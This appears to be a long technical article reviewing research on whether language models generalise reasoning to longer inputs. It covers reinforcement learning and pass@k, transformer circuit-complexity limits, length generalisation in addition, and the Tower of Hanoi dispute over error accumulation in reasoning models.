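Pass@k has a weakness as a test of new abilities. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so with unlimited attempts the base model would eventually write any solution. The practical limit on attempts therefore matters. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently. It will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, so 64 attempts will probably all fail. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, about 60% of attempts succeed. The model now usually solves a problem that it would probably have failed in 64 attempts before training, even though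 it has learned no new type of step.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar argument that reinforcement learning adds abilities. Practising small tasks that a model can already solve enables it to build longer solutions that the base model lacked. The paper also points to experiments with artificial tasks such as Countdown, in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Pass@k rose substantially after training in these experiments, which is hard to explain if training only makes existing solutions more frequent.

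Reinforcement learning needs some initial success, because a model that never finds a correct answer never receives a reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes an emerging consensus that this training mostly makes a model better at selecting correct answers on problems the base model can already solve, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of what it can solve. This is consistent with the logic puzzles in OMEGA, where gains extended to harder problems, and with the greatest common divisor problems, where performance at the hardest level did not improve. The evidence for a fixed limit is weak, since 1,000 problems is little training. *ProRL* (2025) argued that prolonged training expands the range of problems a model can solve.

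### Do the results apply to large models?

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the blogger Sean Goedecke objects that DataAlchemy's main model, with about 600,000 parameters, is too small to reveal much about reasoning models. He considers shifting letters to be computation rather than reasoning, because the solver follows a fixed sequence and never has to choose between approaches or abandon a bad one. He also notes that Zhao and colleagues did not compare their models with people, who also struggle outside their own fields.

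The objection about computation is weak for unbounded reasoning, which often means following a fixed procedure for as long as necessary. Zhao and colleagues saw the same failures in models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained from scratch. But training a larger model on the same few combinations still gives it no evidence of others, so this does not test the effect of diverse data.

The fine-tuned models were pretrained on diverse data, then trained on about 3 million examples in one narrow format. Afterwards they could apply two operations perfectly but could not apply one on its own. This suggests that fine-tuning taught them a rigid template, and it is little evidence of what they could have done before. A fairer test would explain the operations in words to a model without this fine-tuning.

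Chain of thought does better in other controlled experiments, so the failures in DataAlchemy are not a general property of the method. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, found that models trained only on questions and answers failed on new compound tasks even after more than 10 million examples, and that the level of detail in worked solutions mattered. *Learning Minimal Contexts* starts from the observation that models trained on worked steps can generalise strongly to inputs entirely outside the training data.

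Tong and colleagues also found that coverage helped a larger, pretrained model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on roughly 1,000 mathematics problems about gains and losses. Accuracy rose from 70% to 82% when the problems covered as many different sets of operations as possible, but only to 72% when there were fewer problems with ten solutions each. They did not repeat the test of longer routes at that scale, so recursive instability remains a finding about small models that answer without written reasoning.

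Researchers on both sides who were interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) all acknowledged that failures, especially in smaller open models, may not carry over to the newest systems. Successes in small models are easier to extend. If an eight-layer transformer can plan routes on maps where it has never practised, transformers can learn a rule that does not depend on particular examples. A failure shows only that one model did not learn the rule from one training set, and large models are trained on very different data.

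## Adding numbers longer than any in training

Tong and colleagues' route-planning models learned a rule that worked on new maps but failed on longer routes. Long addition is a cleaner test of length, because every extra column needs the same 200 cases and theorists know how much computation the task takes. A transformer could fail at it because no choice of parameters gives the right answer at every length, or because such parameters exist but training on short sums does not find them.

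### A shortcut that looks like addition

Language models normally write the leading digit of a number first, but the leading digit of a sum can depend on the last digits of the numbers being added. For example, 9998 + 1 is 9999, but 9999 + 1 is 10000. In the second sum, the carry from the ones column passes through every 9 and becomes a new leading digit. A model that writes the leading digit first has to work out how far the carry will travel before it writes any of the answer.

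Long carry chains are rare in random sums. If the two digits in a column add up to 10 or more, which happens in 45% of cases, the column produces a carry. If they add up to 8 or less, which happens in another 45%, it doesn't. In the remaining 10%, they add up to exactly 9, and the column produces a carry only if it receives one from the column to its right. A model can therefore find nearly every carry by checking a few neighbouring columns.

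Suppose a model works out each carry by checking only the three columns to the right, and assumes there is no carry if each of them adds up to 9. It will get about 99.7% of random ten-digit sums right but more than a third of random 1,000-digit sums wrong, because a longer sum has more places where a carry can pass through three such columns. Given 9999 + 1, it answers 0000. It gets the last four digits right but misses the leading 1, because the three columns it checks for that digit each add up to 9 and the carry starts further right, in the ones column. The shortcut makes no mistakes on numbers of up to three digits, so no quantity of three-digit examples could rule it out.

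*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in small transformers trained from scratch. With labels to mark matching digits, models that wrote the leading digit first could add random numbers longer than any in training, but they failed on 50-digit sums in which a carry passes through every digit, as in 381 + 619 = 1000. When the researchers changed the training data so that carry chains of every length were equally common, the models managed these sums too.

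### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists compare transformers with circuits to find out what a transformer can represent at all. A circuit is a network of gates without loops, each of which computes one bit from its inputs. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The circuits may use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, each with any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Informally, these are the problems that enough processors working in parallel can solve in a fixed number of steps.

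Addition belongs to TC0 because a circuit does not have to pass the carry along one column at a time. Number the columns from the right. Let g(j) mean that the digits in column j add up to 10 or more, and p(k) that the digits in column k add up to exactly 9. A carry enters column i exactly when

g(j) and p(j+1) and … and p(i−1)

holds for at least one column j to the right of i. In 9999 + 1, the first column adds up to 10 and the next three to 9, so a carry enters column 5. A circuit can test every possible j at the same time and combine the results with one OR gate. Longer numbers need more gates (about n²/2 of these tests for n digits) but no more depth.

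*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proved that a transformer that answers in a single pass cannot solve any problem outside TC0. The proof assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extended the result to far higher precision than any real computer would use. The limit arises because a transformer processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, which also makes training on trillions of tokens practical. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* argues that any other architecture built for training on that scale will probably face similar restrictions.

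Some simple tasks probably lie outside TC0. One is working out where each of five cups in a row ends up after a long list of shuffles, each of which rearranges all five. Mathematicians call this composing permutations. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that the task is as hard as any in NC1, a class that contains TC0, so a TC0 solution would make the two classes equal. Most theorists believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it. With four cups or fewer, the shuffles break down into simpler operations and the task stays inside TC0. A program that could track the pieces in any sequence of chess moves could also solve the five-cup task, so Barrington's result matters outside puzzles.

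### What written steps add

A person would solve the cup problem by writing down the order after each shuffle. A transformer can do the same in a chain of thought, so each pass through its layers has to apply only one shuffle. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) showed that written steps let a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve problems that would otherwise need more layers as they grew.

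*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) studied how the benefit of a chain of thought depends on its length. According to a summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), transformers can solve exactly the problems in P if the number of steps can grow as a fixed power of the input length. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, including sorting, finding shortest routes and composing permutations.

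With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, which makes it Turing complete. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, describes how the proofs usually work. The written tokens record the machine's current state and memory contents, and each pass through the layers computes the machine's next step.

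These theorems assume that the transformer can read back everything it has written, however long the text becomes, and that it never makes a mistake. A real model has a finite context window, so it eventually runs out of memory.

The theorems also do not show that training will find the right parameters, or that parameters fitted to short examples will work on long ones. The TC0 limit does not tell us when a given model will fail. A large enough transformer could in principle handle every list of up to 1,000 shuffles in a single pass, since the theorem only rules out a transformer that works for lists of every length. The limit also does not explain failures at addition, which is in TC0.

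### Programs without loops

Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to predict which tasks a transformer will still perform correctly on inputs longer than those in training. They started from RASP, a small programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. A RASP program can apply a function to every token or collect information from earlier tokens, as attention does. It has no loops, and a transformer needs at most one layer to carry out each line.

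Their version, RASP-L, also restricts what a program can do with positions. A program may compare two positions or move to the next or previous one. It may not do arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of a text, because parameters that support such arithmetic for texts of 20 tokens may not work for texts of 50.

According to the RASP-L conjecture, a transformer that has mastered a task at the training lengths is likely to extend it to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program. The conjecture rests on the idea that training tends to find the shortest program that fits the examples. The shortcut for carries shows why the training data need this variety.

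Transformers trained to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 100. Those trained only on sequences of equal length did not generalise to longer ones in this way. The models also did well at sorting and at finding the most frequent symbol in a list.

Models could copy texts longer than those in training only when no symbol occurred twice. A model can then find the symbol it has just written in the original and write the one that follows. Models trained on up to 40 different symbols copied 50 perfectly. When a text consists of only two symbols, the last one written occurs in many places, so the model has to track its exact position. The models failed on longer texts of this kind.

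They also failed at addition and at parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s. Accuracy was no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training. The carry is only part of the difficulty of addition. The model must first find the two digits in each column, and the distance between them depends on the numbers' length. Finding them requires the arithmetic on positions that is not allowed in RASP-L.

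The conjecture has weaknesses. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a short program may not be enough, because a large transformer starts with random parameters that mix many computations together, and training may never single out the right one. Zhou and colleagues also failed to find simple RASP-L programs for the hard tasks, but they did not prove that none exist.

### From a conjecture to a theorem

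*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addressed both gaps with C-RASP, a more precisely defined language. A C-RASP program counts the earlier positions that meet some condition, then adds, subtracts or compares the counts. For example, to decide whether a string contains more a's than b's, it counts both and compares the totals. The paper's version also lets a program check a token's near neighbours and use repeating patterns of positions, such as every second one.

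They proved that an idealised learner will generalise to longer inputs on any task that has such a program. For each context length n, the learner is given the right output for every input up to half that length. It then chooses a transformer that is close to the simplest of those that fit these outputs exactly. The measure of simplicity penalises extra layers, high precision, large parameters and attention between distant positions. From some value of n onwards, the chosen transformer is also right on all inputs up to length n.

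The proof works because the penalty leaves only finitely many candidate algorithms. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some finite length, so long enough training inputs eliminate them all. The theorem does not give the length at which this happens. Unlike the idealised training in the theorem, real training uses a sample of the possible inputs and adjusts parameters gradually instead of searching for the simplest solution.

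Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program can perform addition. If a task has a C-RASP program and its input is cut in the middle, a short summary of the first half is enough to complete the computation on the second. The size of this summary grows only with the logarithm of the input length. When each half holds one of the numbers to be added, the summary must capture every digit of the first number. A number of n digits contains about 3.3n bits, so the summary is too small once the numbers are long enough. For the same reason, no C-RASP program can copy arbitrary text.

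The predictions held up in experiments with small transformers trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of 101 to 150. One set of tests used 17 simple string patterns. The researchers found C-RASP programs for 13 of them and proved that none exist for the other four. The transformers handled the longer inputs for the 13 patterns with programs but not for the other four. One of those four tasks, which is easy for people, was to decide whether the last letter other than e in a string of a's, b's and e's is a b.

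All the tasks they tested belong to TC0, so membership in TC0 could not predict which tasks models would succeed or fail on, but C-RASP did. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) describes the same pattern for another group of tasks, all within TC0. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trained models on strings of up to 200 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for languages with a C-RASP program and fell with length for the rest, regardless of the models' random initialisation.

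### Helping the model line up the digits

If the main difficulty is finding matching digits, labels should help. Zhou and colleagues put the same letter, which they call an index hint, before digits in the same column, so 54 + 37 became a5b4 + a3b7. The model could then find the digits for column b by looking for the letter b.

They also had the model write the answer from right to left, as b1a9. The last digit written then shows whether to carry a 1 into the next column. If the previous column contained 4 and 5 and the model wrote 0, a carry must have come into that column and another must go out. With both aids, most models trained on numbers of more than 40 digits added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry passed through every column.

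*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reached 100-digit addition after training on numbers of up to 40 digits. It combined index hints with FIRE, a position encoding that adjusts attention according to a learned function of the distance between tokens. Position encodings give a transformer information about where each token is. Without them, attention gets this information only indirectly, from the rule that a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones.

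The 100-digit result was the best of ten runs, and the others varied widely. All ten models had almost the same training error and were perfect on sums of the training lengths. According to *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), such models ranged from near-perfect accuracy on 100-digit sums to 0% on 90-digit sums, though they differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of the training examples. A transformer that can represent addition may therefore learn a general rule in one run and a limited one in the next, and the two cannot be told apart by their accuracy on short sums.

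A more direct approach ties the position encoding to each digit's place in its number. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* does this with Abacus embeddings. Without them, standard transformers struggled to add long numbers even after training on several million examples written from right to left. The researchers concluded that the models found it harder to work out each digit's place than to add. Abacus embeddings extended accurate addition to numbers of 100 digits and beyond.

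*Position Coupling* (2024) gives the same position number to all digits in the same column, including the answer's digit. A single-layer transformer trained this way on numbers of up to 160 digits added 500-digit numbers with high accuracy. Training on up to 40 or 80 digits was not enough. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) instead repeats the same layers more times for longer problems.

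All of these aids give the model part of the solution. Someone who already knew how addition works chose the labels or the encoding, and an encoding designed for columns of digits won't help with most other tasks. General-purpose encodings have a mixed record. The standard one in large language models is RoPE, which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, trained models to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens and tested them on other delays. The text length stayed the same, so no position was new to the model. Models with RoPE did worst on unfamiliar delays, and models with no position encoding did best. For addition, however, models with no position encoding did poorly even on 40-digit sums within the training range unless they had index hints.

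Writing out intermediate steps can also make a suitable program possible for a task that otherwise has none. For parity, Zhou and colleagues labelled each digit and had the model write down the label of every 1, followed by a plus or minus sign for an even or odd count so far. Given a0b0c1d1e0, the model writes "+ c − d +", and the last sign is the answer. Most models trained on strings of more than 35 digits were then perfect on strings of 50. Badly chosen steps lowered accuracy when the task was to find the most frequent symbol, because they were harder to compute than the answer.

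Longer numbers need more labels, but the original C-RASP theorem assumes a fixed vocabulary. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension, C*-RASP, with a similar guarantee for vocabularies that grow during training.

### Longer examples and longer training

The position-coupling model needed examples of 160 digits, and Tong and colleagues found that a few long routes helped where many short ones did not. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) explains why long examples can help. One of its tasks is to decide whether a string contains every letter of a 15-letter alphabet. Only about one in 335,000 random strings of 15 letters does, so a training set of such strings will contain almost no positive cases, whereas about 78% of random 60-letter strings contain every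 letter.

Their theorem gives a threshold length, which depends on the task and the size of the model. If the training examples are shorter than this threshold, no number of them guarantees success on longer strings. Just above it, the guarantee requires an enormous number of examples, but this number falls exponentially as the examples get longer. With a two-letter alphabet and a threshold of 20, for instance, lengthening the examples from 20 to 40 letters reduces the required number by a factor of at least 500,000. Beyond that point, extra length helps much less.

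Henry and colleagues trained small transformers in the ordinary way and found the same trade-off on three kinds of task when they tested them on strings five times as long as those in training. The theorem covers only transformers of limited precision without position encodings, which cannot even determine which of two letters is more common. It therefore does not apply to addition, and its constants are too large to predict how many examples a real model needs. But random sums have the same problem as random strings, because a carry that crosses ten columns is so rare that the training data may not include one unless someone adds it on purpose.

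More training on examples of the same length can make a model worse at handling longer ones. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, trained a transformer with 400 million parameters on passages of about 2,000 tokens and tested it on texts two to four times as long. Most of the tests involved finding information in a text. With weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters small, performance on the longer texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then declined. Without weight decay, the peak came at 44,000 steps and was 55% higher, but accuracy still fell to almost half of that peak by the end of training. Vasylenko and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the training length.

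Dropout, which randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero during training, reduced the problem when applied at the right point in each layer. After further training with dropout on passages of about 4,000 tokens, SmolLM3, an existing model with 3 billion parameters, could find a hidden item in texts 64 times as long, whereas the original had failed at twice the length. On a broader set of tests, however, its score fell from 84% to 74% at the training length and was only 26% at eight times that length.

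An earlier study found that dropout makes models much worse at adding longer numbers. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute this to where dropout is usually placed in the network, but they did not repeat the addition experiment. Finding an item in a long text is also much easier than carrying out a long procedure without mistakes.

### Repeating one step

*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler procedure than addition. The model reads a list of numbers and gives the remainder when their total is divided by a fixed number, such as 5. It needs to keep only a running remainder and update it for each number, so the task is a basic test of state tracking (keeping an exact record of a situation while a sequence of operations changes it).

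Worked steps helped greatly at lengths seen in training. On lists of up to 20 numbers, a six-layer transformer never learned parity (the remainder after division by 2) from answers alone, but 744 examples were enough when the running remainders were written out. But at twice the training length, accuracy was close to chance for every divisor, with or without written remainders.

An LSTM is an older type of network that reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. When it learned to give the running remainder after each number, it was almost always perfect on lists twice as long as those in training. It failed when it had to read the whole list before writing the remainders.

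Differences in setup may explain the apparent conflict between the result for transformers and the success of Zhou and colleagues on parity. Zhou and colleagues gave their model labels marking positions in the list, and their test strings were less than one and a half times as long as the training strings. Ebrahimi and colleagues based their main transformer on GPT-2, which has a separate learned vector for each position, so the vectors for positions beyond the training length may have been untrained.

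Their other main finding is that a single transformer with written remainders needed about 3.6 times as many examples to learn all lengths from 2 to 10 as separate models, one for each length, needed in total. This result does not depend on unfamiliar positions. If a model learns one step and reuses it, examples of one length should help with the others. The result suggests that the single model instead learned a different solution for each length and that these solutions interfered with each other. The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained models to compose permutations of five objects.

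In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) laid out the multiplication of two binary numbers on a grid, so that each cell's next value depends only on the cells around it. A network with 321 parameters learned this local rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. The network then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits, 683 times the longest training length, by repeating the rule on larger grids. It made no mistakes in any test.

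A small transformer trained on the same grids also predicted each individual step correctly, but when Wei applied it repeatedly to larger grids, its accuracy fell to zero. According to Wei, this happened because attention spreads over the whole grid, so a pattern learned on small grids changes on larger ones. The successful network took input only from neighbouring cells, whose number never changes. However, Wei helped it considerably by designing the grid so that it needed only those neighbours, and by supplying the correct next state for every training step.

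## The Tower of Hanoi and the length of error-free reasoning

Wei's small transformer predicted each step of a multiplication correctly but failed when it had to repeat the steps on larger grids. In June 2025 researchers at Apple described a similar failure in much larger models. Several leading reasoning models could make the opening moves of a simple puzzle but almost never finished it when the solution required several hundred moves. The result started a dispute over whether such a failure shows that a model cannot reason, or only that it makes occasional mistakes that ruin a long answer.

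### The puzzle

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and n discs of different sizes, which start on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

The usual solution is recursive, which means that it solves the puzzle by first solving a smaller puzzle of the same kind. Move the top n − 1 discs to the middle peg, move the largest disc to the third peg, then move the other n − 1 discs on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves for n discs, then

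M(n) = 2 · M(n − 1) + 1

and M(1) = 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three discs take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. No shorter solution exists.

A solver can also work without recursion. On odd-numbered moves, it shifts the smallest disc to the next peg in a fixed cycle. On even-numbered moves, it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc in place. A taller tower therefore takes more moves, but the moves are no harder, and the solver has to remember where the discs are.

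### Apple's experiment

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used the tower and three other puzzles whose size can be varied. In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue counters face each other across one empty square and must change places, which takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern. A simulator checked every move, which showed where a solution first went wrong.

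The study mainly compared pairs of models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its conventional counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. It also tested o3-mini and a smaller model derived from R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

On the smallest puzzles, the conventional models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the largest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning solved the five-disc tower (31 moves) almost every time but began to fail at eight discs, and every model had a size beyond which it almost never succeeded.

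The models' reasoning first grew longer as the puzzle got larger. It then got shorter near the point of failure, although the models mostly had plenty of tokens left. The drop was steepest in o3-mini and milder in Claude.

Shojaee and colleagues then included the solution procedure in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. The models still failed at about the same number of disks, even though carrying out a method should take much less work than finding one.

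The number of moves a puzzle required predicted its difficulty poorly. Claude often made about 100 moves on the ten-disc tower before its first error, but only about four on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had seen few of the larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. They concluded that reasoning models lack general problem-solving abilities that hold up beyond a certain level of complexity.

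### Output limits and impossible crossings

In *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen attributed the models' failures to the design of the tests. A full list of moves for a large tower exceeds a model's output limit, and some models' answers had mentioned this limit. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) calculated that, at about eight tokens per move, the 8,191 moves for 13 discs take about 65,500 tokens, which exceeds the limit even if the model does no reasoning. When Lawsen asked for a program that generates the moves instead of the moves themselves, several models did well on towers they had supposedly been unable to solve. This shows that the models could write such a program, which many textbooks print, but not that they could carry out the procedure themselves.

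Lawsen also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. Under the rules, a boat that holds three can get at most five pairs across. Apple had tested larger groups with the same boat and counted every answer as a failure.

In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed towers of more than 12 discs and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. Neither change affects the main finding, because accuracy had already begun to collapse at seven or eight discs and, for most models, at three pairs. The solution for eight discs takes only about 2,000 tokens, at eight tokens a move. The models also made their first error long before they could have run out of tokens, typically within the first 100 or so of the 1,023 moves for ten discs and at around move 40 of the 255 for eight.

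Apple's instructions made the answers longer than necessary by telling the models to write out every move of each solution they considered. But when Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, repeated the test on towers of up to eight discs with a limit of 30,000 tokens, accuracy still collapsed even though no answer reached the limit.

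Shojaee and colleagues also tested the suggestion that random token choices cause the errors. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. The model failed at eight discs, whereas it had solved 18% of those towers with ordinary random sampling. Another criticism was that giving the models the procedure could not help with the tower because they had already memorised it. The researchers therefore repeated that experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again found no meaningful improvement.

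### A few moves at a time

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the length of the answer was the problem by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position and asking for only the next few moves. The model still failed consistently from about eight discs. It also wrote less per request beyond that point, so avoiding a very long answer cannot fully explain the shorter reasoning that Apple saw. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling with as few as four discs. They usually broke no rules but moved discs back and forth without making progress.

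The River Crossing results changed greatly once the researchers used only solvable puzzles. Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which requires almost 200 crossings. A simple routine solves this case: two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and the next pair joins them. The hardest cases were four and five pairs in a boat for three, where few sequences work and the solver has to search for one. Apple's River Crossing result is therefore mostly evidence about search. The Tower of Hanoi needs no search, so it is a better test of repeating a known procedure.

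Su and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, without extended reasoning, solve a simulated tower one move at a time. The software blocked illegal moves and reported the new position, so the models no longer had to keep track of the discs. They still failed on smaller towers than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, and they often got stuck in loops. The researchers ran each test only once, so the exact sizes at which the models failed are uncertain.

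The loops are hard to explain as occasional slips. The Tower of Hanoi can be solved from every legal position, so a model that could find the right move from any position would recover from a slip. A model that writes the whole solution can follow a familiar sequence from the start, but to choose a move from an arbitrary position, it has to work out which part of the procedure comes next. These models may have learned the sequence better than the procedure.

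*LEAD* (2026) argues instead that failures on long puzzles such as the tower often come from errors in execution rather than an inability to plan. It reports that splitting up the task is necessary for stable performance. A system that used separate model calls for each move completed a tower of more than a million moves without an error.

Tools also helped. Khan and colleagues gave o4-mini River Crossing with five pairs and a boat that holds three. Without tools it failed, and in some attempts it declared the puzzle "logically impossible". When it could write and run Python, it solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four. Its first method was wrong, but it found the mistake by running a simulation and switched to another. GPT-4o, which also had Python, did not check its plan and gave an invalid solution. This evidence comes from case studies of a few conversations. Shojaee and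 colleagues had deliberately excluded tools, and compared their test to an exam in which students must integrate by hand although software could do it.

### The arithmetic of compounding errors

Khan and colleagues also criticised Apple for not calculating how often a model that makes only rare mistakes would fail. Yann LeCun had used this kind of calculation in 2023, in slides arguing that language models that write one token after another are "doomed". Suppose that every step succeeds with the same probability p, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects one. The chance of completing t steps without an error is then pᵗ. The horizon length H is the number of steps at which this chance falls to a chosen level s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives

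H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If p is 0.99 and s is 0.5, H is 0.693 / 0.01005, or about 69 steps. By the same formula, a model needs p = 0.5^(1/1023) to solve ten discs half the time, which is about 0.9993, or one error in roughly 1,500 moves. Each additional disc doubles the number of moves, so the error rate must halve.

The next table shows the chance of solving a tower at three levels of accuracy per move.

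| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

A constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse in a plot of accuracy against the number of discs. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the success rate falls from 77% at eight discs to 2% at 12. The early errors that Shojaee and colleagues reported rule out a lack of room, but they are compatible with a constant error rate. At such a rate, the first error tends to come after the same number of moves however long the solution is, which is early in a long solution.

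But a constant error rate does not fit all of Apple's results. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 discs but fewer than 50 with 12. It also solved the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. If half of its attempts at eight discs had gone wrong by move 40, a constant error rate would predict only 58% success with five discs.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that independent, constant errors fit poorly. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight repetitive tasks, including addition and the Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 different questions. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention add up over the text and cause a wrong token only when they cross a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, a rate of noise, and q, which roughly counts the wrong tokens that compete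 with the right one. When q is 2, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r · c²))

where c is the length of the task. Suppose that accuracy is 50% at some length. At half that length, this formula gives 94%, while a constant error rate gives 71%. At twice the length, the figures are 16% and 25%. Accuracy thus stays high for longer and then drops more steeply, without any sudden loss of the ability to reason. The general formula fitted most of the tasks well, though with systematic deviations in some cases, and it failed completely in one.

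Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more optimistic conclusion than LeCun from the same formula. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a single-step test score but lengthens the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693.

### The running sum

Sinha and colleagues argue that the models Apple tested had the right plan for the tower, since they followed it for many moves, but made mistakes carrying it out. To study execution separately, they devised a task that requires no planning. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn it then receives one or more of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. For example, if "apple" is 34 and "chair" is −12, the total is 34 after "apple" and 22 after "chair".

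The first experiment used one word per turn and tested conventional models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. Larger models went more turns before making an error, although the smaller ones could already do a single step.

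Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant error rate. The cause could be the longer text or the model's own mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Both explanations were partly right. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, and their accuracy fell further as the history contained more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they also became less accurate when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. A likely reason is that pretraining teaches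 a model to continue a text in the same manner, and a text full of wrong totals is more likely to continue with another wrong total.

Self-conditioning cannot cause the first error, so it does not shorten the horizon as the formula defines it. It matters when a model could still recover from an error. Su and colleagues gave their models the full history of earlier moves, so self-conditioning may have contributed to the loops.

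When the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, the effect disappeared, and their accuracy at turn 100 was the same even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue the text in the same way. Another possible reason is that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models worked on each turn afresh. Deleting old turns also helped conventional models, but telling them to check their earlier answers did not reliably fix the problem.

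The last experiment gave each model all the words in a single turn and measured the longest list it could handle with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than about six numbers, while reasoning models could add far more.

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

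GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,800 steps, if errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Its horizon at the usual 50% success rate would then be about 6,800 steps.

A sum is easier than most long procedures because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices (square tables of four numbers), which are probably harder to compute in parallel. Without written reasoning, conventional models could not multiply even two matrices. Written reasoning again considerably increased the number of steps that models could complete.

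### A horizon of 19 to 31 steps

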